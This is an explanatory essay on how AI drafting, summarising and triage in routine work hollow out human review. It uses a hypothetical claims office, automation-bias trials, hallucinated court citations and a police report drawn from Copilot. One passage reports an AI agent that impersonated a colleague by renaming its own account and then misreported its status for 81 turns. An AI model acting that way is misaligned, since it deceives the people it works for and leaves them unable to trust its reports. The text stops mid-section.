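# Cognitive displacement: how AI in routine work removes the human judgment that catches errors

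## Human judgment as a check on errors

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) based on large language models for routine office work, such as drafting letters, condensing files, sorting incoming cases and recommending decisions. An employee usually still reads the result and signs it off. Before AI, that employee had to work out the answer, which exposed mistakes, including those colleagues had made earlier in the process. Cognitive displacement is the loss of the judgment used in working out the answer, even though the step, and often the employee, remains.

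### Six judgment points in one office

A judgment point is a step in a process where someone must reach a conclusion from the material of a case before the case moves on, such as whether a storm caused a leak or whether a policy had lapsed by the date of an accident. Typing in a claim number is not a judgment point, because a clerk can do it without thinking about the claim.

A hypothetical insurer's claims office handles 10,000 household claims a month. Before the office buys any AI, its staff take each claim through up to six steps.

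| Step | What the employee has to settle | A mistake that settling it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Triaging | How urgent and how complicated the claim is | A "minor leak" whose photographs show a sagging ceiling |
| Summarising | Which facts in a forty-page file matter | A plumber's report that dates the leak to before the policy began |
| Drafting | What the insurer will pay, and why | A refusal that rests on an exclusion the policy does not contain |
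| Reviewing | Whether a colleague reached the right decision | A deduction that the colleague made twice |
| Escalating | Whether the case needs a specialist or a senior | A third claim for the same carpet |
| Approving | Whether the insurer should commit itself to the payment | A payment of £48,000 on a policy with a £40,000 limit |

Only reviewing and approving look like checks, but the other four tasks also catch errors as a by-product. For example, a handler writing a refusal letter looks for the exclusion clause and discovers it is not there. Because nobody designed letter-writing as a safeguard, it probably isn't on any list of safeguards, and an office that hands the drafting to AI may not notice that it has lost one.

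AI can be used at each of these steps. It can sort the queue, write the summary and the letter, compare the letter with the policy, pick out the cases for a specialist, and give a recommendation to the person who approves.

### How successive checks reduce error

An escaped error is one that passes every check and takes effect: the insurer pays the wrong sum, or refuses a valid claim. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it finds. With these two terms, the number of escapes follows from a short formula:

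escaped errors = N × q × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

N is the number of cases, q is the share of cases that contain an error before any checking, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the catch rates of the successive checks, so each bracket is the share of errors that one check misses.

Suppose that 2% of the office's 10,000 monthly claims contain an error when they reach the reviewer, which makes 200 errors a month. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, 160 go back for correction and the other 40 are the baseline for missed errors. If the office adds an approver who catches half of those 40, only 20 are missed, so the two people together catch 90% of the errors.

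The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, meaning that the approver is as likely to catch an error the reviewer missed as any other error. Suppose instead that the reviewer missed those 40 because the document that reveals the error is at the back of the file, where the approver does not look either. The approver then catches none of the 40 instead of half. Errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

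The formula is crude in other ways. It counts a £5 error the same as a £50,000 one, assumes that somebody corrects what the check finds, and leaves out the new errors a checker makes by altering a correct answer. But it separates two effects of AI that are easy to confuse. AI may lower q, by making fewer mistakes than the staff did, and it may lower d, by leaving the reviewer with no real view of the claim. Whether more or fewer errors escape depends on both. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to zero, q would have to fall from 2% to 0.4% for the office to stay at 40 escapes.

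### A working definition of cognitive displacement

Cognitive displacement is the loss of a human judgment at a judgment point because AI now makes it, or prepares it so fully that the person forms no view of their own. In the claims office, AI makes the judgment when a program sends a claim to the fast-payment queue before anyone has looked at it. It prepares the judgment when a handler opens a claim, reads a summary, a recommended decision and a finished letter, and clicks "accept". A handler who reads the same letter, opens the policy, checks the clause and agrees has formed a view, so no judgment has been lost. The definition applies whether or not the AI is right. Human judgment can be missing from a thousand correct decisions in a row, and the loss matters when the next decision is wrong.

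"Cognitive displacement" has no settled meaning in the literature, so the definition used here is a working one. Marvin Starominski-Uehara, in EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), uses the phrase for students who begin by editing AI drafts and gradually become unable to tell their own thoughts from the machine's. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) uses "displacement" for harmful replacements of human cognitive labour, such as an image generator in place of an artist. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) proposes "expansion–displacement", an untested prediction that AI opens new ideas to a person while making some of the person's own lines of thought less likely to continue.

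Two medical articles come closer to cognitive displacement but use other names for it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes "cognitive substitution", which happens when AI supplies a diagnosis or recommendation before the surgeon has analysed the case independently. It contrasts a navigation system, which can show a surgeon where an implant is, with an AI system, which may recommend where it should be. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses "cognitive delegation" for the point at which outside systems take over weighing the evidence and planning the treatment. Both articles focus on what happens to clinicians and their reasoning, whereas the working definition concerns whether anyone at a given step in the work still forms a view that could catch an error.

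Four better-known ideas lie nearby.

- **Job loss** takes the employee away, and Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will also reshape the value of human expertise, whereas cognitive displacement can happen in an office where everyone keeps the same post.
- **Cognitive offloading**, as Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, describe it, means using a support such as a calculator to reduce one's own mental work, and a handler who offloads the arithmetic may still decide whether the claim is valid.
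- **"Cognitive debt"**, which O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, traces to a 2025 study of essay writers at the MIT Media Lab, is a cost to a person's own engagement and abilities that builds up with reliance on AI, while a judgment can vanish from a process on the first day.
- **"Cognitive surrender"** is the term of Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is one way to lose a judgment but leaves out the claims that AI settles before a person sees them.

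Of the four, surrender has the most direct experimental support. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles, let some of them consult a chatbot, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to it also raised people's confidence, even after errors. The pattern persisted when participants were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each one. Puzzles differ from insurance claims, and the participants had no professional duty to answer correctly, but their accuracy followed the chatbot's, which is roughly what we would expect to see if people had stopped using their own judgment.

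The case for cognitive debt is weaker. The MIT study had 54 participants, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treat it as "suggestive at most". Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the same study, also argue for a more conservative reading. Offloading need not do much harm to memory. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports three earlier experiments in which people who offloaded did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test afterwards. When the experimenters announced the test in advance and still made people offload, the memory loss almost vanished. This fits the distinction above, since people can hand part of a task to a tool and still remember the material if they have a reason to.

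### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The worry is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms with some flight-deck examples, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Engineers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system, and call for help or take over when it fails.

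Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost that skill by the time a fault occurs, when the plant is behaving strangely and the operator needs to be better than average. The operator also needs a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

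Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations at the speed it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could determine which ones to accept.

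Not all of this applies to a claims office. A claim can wait while someone reviews it, and the half-hour limit comes from people watching for rare signals, not people reading documents. Some answers are also easier to check than to produce. Anyone can see in a few seconds that £48,000 exceeds a £40,000 limit, however the AI arrived at the sum. But the reviewer faces the impossible task again when the answer depends on weighing the whole file, because the only way to check it is to redo the work.

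Researchers also still disagree about how much AI erodes skill. Cash and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before an AI detection tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. Margondai and colleagues list objections to the study: the two groups of patients differed, only nineteen endoscopists took part, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

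After Bainbridge, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, named two habits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recounts flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the system had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had access to information that would have exposed the fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Users of these agents have to supervise plans and actions that arrive faster than they can read them.

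### A control that survives only in the records

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors. Senior managers, auditors and regulators seldom watch a control being carried out and instead read the record of it. In the claims office, the record for one month shows 10,000 claims, 10,000 reviews and 10,000 signatures, and it would show the same whether the reviewers had caught 160 of the 200 errors or none. A nominal review is one that the office records as done but that could not or did not catch errors.

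Auditors knew before AI that a signed-off review may not be an effective check. PCAOB (2013), which oversees company auditors in the United States, issued a practice alert on topics where its inspection reports had frequently cited significant deficiencies, including the testing of management review controls. According to guidance from the Center for Audit Quality (2019), verifying that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective. An auditor typically needs evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and of the conclusions the reviewer reached.

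AI makes that evidence harder to trust, since it can write the reviewer's notes as easily as the letter under review. O'Sullivan asks what happens to a culture when an analyst's report no longer implies that the analyst understood the subject. The same question applies on a small scale to a claims file. A well-argued settlement letter used to be fair evidence that somebody had read the policy, but now someone who hasn't read it may have produced the letter with AI.

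People rely on the listed controls when they make other decisions. A manager who believes that the reviewers catch 80% of errors may raise the payment limit, drop the approver's check as a duplicate, or assure a regulator that a person decides every claim. That assurance matters because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. The World Economic Forum article argues that such frameworks assume a competent human check, and that once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided, oversight "becomes a signature". It also claims that this is already true in many cases, but gives no figures.

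A nominal review leads an office to underestimate how many errors get through, and in that respect it is worse than no review. If the claims office had abolished its review, its list of controls would show a gap, and the office could plan for 200 errors a month. With the nominal review in place, it plans for only 40, and the other 160 turn up later as complaints and overpayments or are never found.

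## How AI drafts and summaries shape the reader's judgment

Without AI, a claims handler writing a settlement letter starts with the file. With an AI drafting tool, the handler starts with a summary and a finished letter that a language model has produced from the file. The file is one click away, but the handler can easily leave it closed because the summary seems to contain everything they would have looked for. The handler then only edits the letter, for example by softening a phrase, correcting a misspelt name or moving a paragraph.

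Someone editing an AI draft can accept its conclusion and decide only how to express it. A claims handler, for example, can improve every sentence of a refusal letter without knowing whether the policy supports the refusal. The editing still feels like work on the claim, and the changes it leaves in the document look like scrutiny.

Fluent writing probably makes readers less likely to open the file behind a summary. People tend to judge a text true when it is easy to process, as Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on overloaded reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent and assured language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The time needed for checking also matters, since comparing a summary with the whole file uses up the time the office bought the tool to save. According to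 *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Reading the original after an AI summary does not fully undo the summary's effect on the reader's judgment. In a 2026 opinion piece for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Ashutosh Ghildiyal describes a journal editor who asks AI to summarise the peer reviewers' reports before she reads them. He argues that even an accurate summary has already picked out what appears important, and she may never notice a reviewer's hesitation or a concern in a footnote.

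### The pull of a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency for people's later judgments to stay close to the first answer they see. A claims handler who has read "pay £5,850" in an AI draft is likely to ask whether that figure is slightly too high or too low. If the handler had started from the invoices and the policy instead, they might have arrived at £3,000 or decided to pay nothing.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians. This finding is the main argument for having people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

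*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how strongly AI suggestions can sway radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

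Most of the radiologists went along with a wrong rating from the AI even though they had the mammogram in front of them and did not need to open a file or search for a page to check it. But an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is much worse than one a hospital would be likely to keep, and a rating on a scale is simpler to copy than a reasoned decision.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested written AI advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both. Half of the doctors received the chatbot's recommendations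 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three graders, who did not know each doctor's group, marked the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. On the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

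These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. The averages also include participants who didn't use ChatGPT, since only about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course on AI did not prevent the loss. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead tested prompting doctors to check the advice more carefully.

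In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows the effect of wrong information in general. The design supports their objection, because both groups had AI advice and only its correctness differed. To show that AI misleads doctors more than other sources do, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same errors from another source, such as a colleague's note. No group worked without AI, so the 84.9% is not what doctors score unaided. Some of the gap could therefore reflect help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the wrong advice.

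*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers also did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. So wrong advice misleads people who would otherwise have got the answer right. It remains unclear whether it misleads them more because it comes from AI.

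The open question of whether a colleague's wrong note would have fooled the same doctors matters less to an employer than it may seem. Either way, the doctors failed to catch the error, and AI can supply a ready-made answer for every case. But colleagues also write misleading notes, so an office should look at how often AI versions are wrong compared with the human versions they replace, and whether readers can notice the difference.

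### A true summary without the decisive fact

An AI summary can mislead without containing a single false statement. Suppose the claims office's tool produces this from a forty-page file:

> Mrs Hale reported water damage to her kitchen on 14 March. Her policy covers escape of water up to £40,000, with an excess of £350. A plumber traced the leak to a joint under the bath and replaced the joint the next day. Photographs show a stained ceiling and two swollen cupboards. The lower of two repair quotes is £6,200. She has made no previous claims.

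The excess is the part of a loss that the customer pays, so the tool recommends a payment of £5,850. A careful handler checks the six sentences against the file and finds them all correct. But on page 31 the plumber notes that the joists under the bath had been wet for at least six months. The policy began on 1 March, so the damage is older than the cover and the insurer owes nothing under this policy.

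If the model had invented a start date of 13 March for the leak, the handler could have checked it against the plumber's report and seen the conflict. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the handler can find it only by reading the whole file or by reading the summary with a question already in mind, such as when the leak started. Handlers who write their own summaries have to ask such questions to decide what to include.

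Omissions can also hurt the customer. Page 12 might contain an email in which the insurer agreed to start the cover the previous June. If the summary included the plumber's remark but left out the email, it would lead the handler to refuse a valid claim.

### How often AI summaries are wrong

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 1.47% for hallucinations (statements the source does not support) and 3.45% for omissions in clinical summaries. The researchers, from Tortus, a company that sells AI note-taking software, had a language model write notes on 25 transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors under 18 different set-ups, for a total of 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change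 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The two percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of sentences in the notes and the second is a share of sentences in the transcripts. Counting errors per note makes the difference clearer.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
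| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. They also took more work to find, since the doctors had to review almost four times as many sentences. An office that checks only what is in the summary misses the more common kind of serious error.

Clinicians' own notes also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that they average at least one error and four omissions each, so the AI notes had fewer false statements and about as many gaps. But a doctor who was at the consultation may notice that the note leaves out the patient's allergy. The handler of Mrs Hale's claim never heard the plumber, and so could not notice an omission that way.

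The results also depended heavily on the instructions to the model. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 with one version of the prompt to 10 with another, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. When the model first extracted the facts and then wrote the note from them, which seemed a more careful method, it produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations. A supplier who changes a prompt could therefore change the error rate without anyone at the claims office noticing.

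*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates, with the Tortus figure at the very bottom. Part of the spread may come from how researchers count. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences in the Tortus data had been in a different note, 42% of notes would have contained a hallucination. Rates also depend on the task and the model. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, from November 2025, reports rates of 23–25% for small models that summarised reports of stroke operations, and the most common hallucination was the wrong side of the body. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), which covers 100 emergency visits, older GPT models wrote mostly accurate summaries but sometimes invented or left out relevant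 information, though errors had a low potential for harm on average.

Developers have since replaced most of these models with better ones, so current rates are probably lower. But claims offices cannot assume that rates from medicine apply to their own work, and safety has had little attention even in medicine. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

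### A court order with invented cases

In 2025 a judge in Clayton County, Georgia, denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. The order cited cases that did not exist, and several people read it before anyone objected.

The first was the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, who used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign. She later acknowledged that nobody had independently verified the citations. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). This custom is older than AI, and it was safer when lawyers normally had to find a case before they could cite it.

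Judge Jewel Scott then read, or could have read, the draft. Leslie's proposed order was 37 pages and the signed order was 33, but both contained the same number of citations, according to Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'*. How carefully Scott read the draft is unknown, but somebody cut four pages and left the invented cases in, which is consistent with editing without opening the sources.

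Payne's lawyer on appeal, Andrew Fleischman, had good reason to look for faults in the order, but he missed them too. The Supreme Court of Georgia raised the problem at the hearing in March 2026. Fleischman apologised in court and told the justices, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief."

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Justice Land, 2026), the court listed nine citations in the trial court's order that were either fictitious or did not support the point, and then noted two more. It vacated the order, suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, and told the trial court to write a new order itself rather than use one prepared by either side's lawyers. That last instruction returns the judgment to the trial judge, because a judge who writes the order has to find the law.

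A year earlier, a more attentive reader had caught the same kind of error in a Georgia divorce case. The wife pointed out in her appeal that the trial court had relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer, who appeared to have prepared the order, responded with a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). The judges suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the fictitious cases got into the order.

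Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that in June 2026 the appeals court criticised another lawyer-drafted order that cited at least one hallucinated case and ignored binding Georgia precedent. Anyone can discover the invented case by looking it up, but a reader has to know or research the law to notice the missing precedent. Courts are not unusually careless. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer-science conferences in 2025 had at least two probably hallucinated references, all of which had passed peer review.

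### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their club's match at Aston Villa three weeks later. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the decision on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report of their evidence.

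The report listed Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, reports that a member of the force traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

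Whoever ran the search could have checked a fixture list. The commander who prepared the report included the match, and the force's intelligence structure, which was meant to validate such material, did not see everything in the report. The officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it. The report then went to the advisory group. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that the group did not challenge the police's evidence enough. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he corrected himself in writing. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

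The invented match entered the record eight days after the decision, so it did not cause the ban. Other AI material may have had more influence. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that some of the police's claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. A police letter to the group's chair on 10 October, before the decision, also contained some information from an AI search.

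AI does not explain the whole failure. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The October report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but official Dutch reports recorded one Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had assessed those Dutch reports during its planning and still passed on the wrong account. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff.

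The Georgia and Birmingham errors became public because they were fabrications that a single search could expose. Omissions, such as a plumber's remark that was left out, seldom make the news. Publicly known cases therefore probably overstate how common fabrication is relative to omission.

### What drafting aids gain

Many AI summaries are as good as an expert's or better. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2023), physicians compared AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records with summaries by medical experts. They rated 45% of the AI summaries as equal, 36% as better, and about a fifth as worse. Models have improved a great deal since then.

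Correct advice also helps people make better decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in the study of 223 health professionals, sound AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, though this figure presumably refers to odds rather than probability. Anchoring contributes to this gain because it pulls people towards a first answer, which helps when that answer is right.

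Naito reports that, in a dataset of more than two million preprints, researchers who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Faster writing leaves others with more to read. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

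## How AI triage and escalation hide errors

An office that receives more cases than its staff can read may use AI to choose which ones they read. In triage, the AI scores each case on how likely it is to need attention. Cases above the office's threshold go to a person, and the rest proceed without one, for example straight to payment. A handler who gets a misleading AI summary can still open the file, but a claim that scores below the threshold has no handler to do so.

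### One month of flagged claims

Suppose the claims office uses AI to triage its 10,000 monthly claims, 100 of which need a person's attention, for example because the damage looks older than the policy. The AI flags 300 claims. Staff read all 300 and find that 70 need attention.

| | Need attention | Do not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and read by staff | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Not flagged, and read by nobody | 30 | 9,670 | 9,700 |
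| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Staff see that 23% of the flags are right. They spend time on each of the 230 false alarms, so they know about them and can correct them. Nobody sees the 30 claims that the AI missed, so the office can't work out that the AI's catch rate is 70%.

Staff see the false alarms but not the missed claims, so the threshold tends to rise. They complain about false alarms, and a manager raises the threshold until the AI flags only 150 claims, 50 of them correctly. This looks like an improvement because the share of confirmed flags rises from 23% to 33% and staff have half as many claims to read. But the number of missed claims also rises, from 30 to 50, and that increase doesn't appear in any report.

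Something similar may have happened at Noora Health, a non-profit in India whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes two AI systems that picked out emergencies for the nurses. The first used a language model with a list of danger signs, and in daily use it raised too many false alarms. But when clinicians labelled a set of real messages, it turned out to have caught only 56.5% of the emergencies in the test portion, or about 83 of 147. Its replacement caught 81%. In that system, the model only extracts the symptoms, and rules written by clinicians decide whether they amount to an emergency.

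The new system has since flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages, and nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. Jagga and colleagues also report no increase in missed emergencies, but a miss is counted only if a nurse notices it, and they acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make labelling mistakes. Noora's nurses can notice misses because they also answer the unflagged messages, but staff at the claims office have no such chance if it pays unflagged claims automatically.

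The missed cases may also differ from the caught ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits an AI label for job advertisements that offer remote work. A researcher who read only the flagged advertisements would have found the label almost always right. The model caught jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short advertisement but missed those that mentioned it once in a long one, and the long advertisements were for better-paid jobs. A claims triage system with the same weakness would do worst on long files, where a plumber's remark might appear on page 31, and those are probably the expensive claims.

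### The selective-labels problem

Researchers call outcome data "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and gives an example from his own work for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether AI could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower repaid, but when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

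Child-protection hotlines have the same gap, since an agency learns the outcome only for the calls it investigates. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates how this gap affects an AI trained on such records. In the simulation, every method that learned from outcomes lost accuracy when the outcomes of screened-out calls were missing.

In the claims office, the AI itself chooses which claims the staff review, so their verdicts don't reveal how many it missed. If it missed *m* claims, its catch rate is 70 / (70 + *m*), which could range from 100% if it missed none to 0.7% if all 9,700 unflagged claims needed attention. Neither extreme is believable, but the staff's verdicts fit both equally well.

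Some missed claims do come to light later, but they aren't a representative sample, because customers who receive too little are more likely to complain than those who receive too much. Retraining the AI on the staff's verdicts doesn't fix this either, because the verdicts cover 230 false alarms but none of the 30 missed claims.

Statistical correction has limits too. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard methods for adjusting a biased sample often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the harder situation in which the decision maker, such as a judge, also saw things that nobody recorded. Its methods can give a single estimate instead of a range only under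 certain assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A fixed threshold breaks that assumption, because a claim below it has no chance of being read.

The claims office can look for missed claims by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones, whereas the lender would have to risk money on refused applicants to learn whether they repay. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a similar check on an AI system that looks for problems with patients' medicines. Clinicians confirmed a problem in 46 of 51 flagged patients and found none in 44 unflagged ones. This is encouraging, but an audit has to be much larger where misses are rare. A random sample of 44 unflagged claims from the claims office would contain none of its 30 missed claims about 87% of the time.

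### Escalation without suspicion

Triage sorts cases when they arrive. Escalation happens later, when whoever is handling a case passes it to someone more senior. A clerk typing up a carpet claim might remember a claim for the same carpet in the spring, or notice that a builder's invoice looks like one from another customer. The clerk's task doesn't include looking for such things, and no rule mentions them, but the clerk finds the claim odd and asks a supervisor.

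An AI that handles claims escalates one if a rule requires it or if its confidence is low. The rules cover only what somebody has thought of. Noora's clinicians began with 231 rules and have added 48 since the system went live. That is a sensible way to run it, but somebody has to come across an uncovered emergency before anyone can write a rule for it. If nobody in an office reads the cases the AI settles, a gap in the rules can last for years.

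Triage based on confidence has a different weakness. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a design in which a classifier lists the answers it cannot rule out. The system releases the case if only "negative" is on the list, flags it if only "positive" is, and defers it to a person if both or neither are. A positive case that the classifier confidently takes for negative is therefore released without review. The audit measures the share of positive cases released this way, which an office would not learn from the deferred cases alone.

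Even when an AI's confidence estimates are accurate, it settles some cases wrongly. Suppose it settles 9,000 claims at 99% confidence and escalates the other 1,000 to staff at 80% confidence. If those estimates are correct, it is wrong on 90 of the claims it settles and 200 of those it escalates, so staff get a chance to catch 200 of the 290 errors. If it is actually right on only 97% of the claims it settles, 270 of them are wrong, but staff cannot tell this from the 1,000 claims they review, which look the same as before.

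AI agents can also carry on despite evidence of a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. The paper also describes a separate run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A human assistant would probably have asked for help much sooner.

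These numbers don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes, because the sample contains only failures. An AI model annotated the runs, and 29 of them came from Magentic-One, a 2024 agent system, so newer agents may do better. People also ignore contrary evidence, as the Birmingham police did with the Dutch reports.

### A simulation of food-assistance reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used a simulation to estimate how much an office loses if its staff check only what AI flags. It looked at SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Starting in October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total, so they have a strong reason to check cases before paying. The simulation took errors that government auditors had found in payments from the 2024 fiscal year and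 assumed which of them an AI would flag, without having an AI review any real case.

It compared three ways of using reviewers. They could check only the AI's flags, ignore the flags and search the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest, or check the flags first and then give unflagged cases an ordinary review in order of risk.

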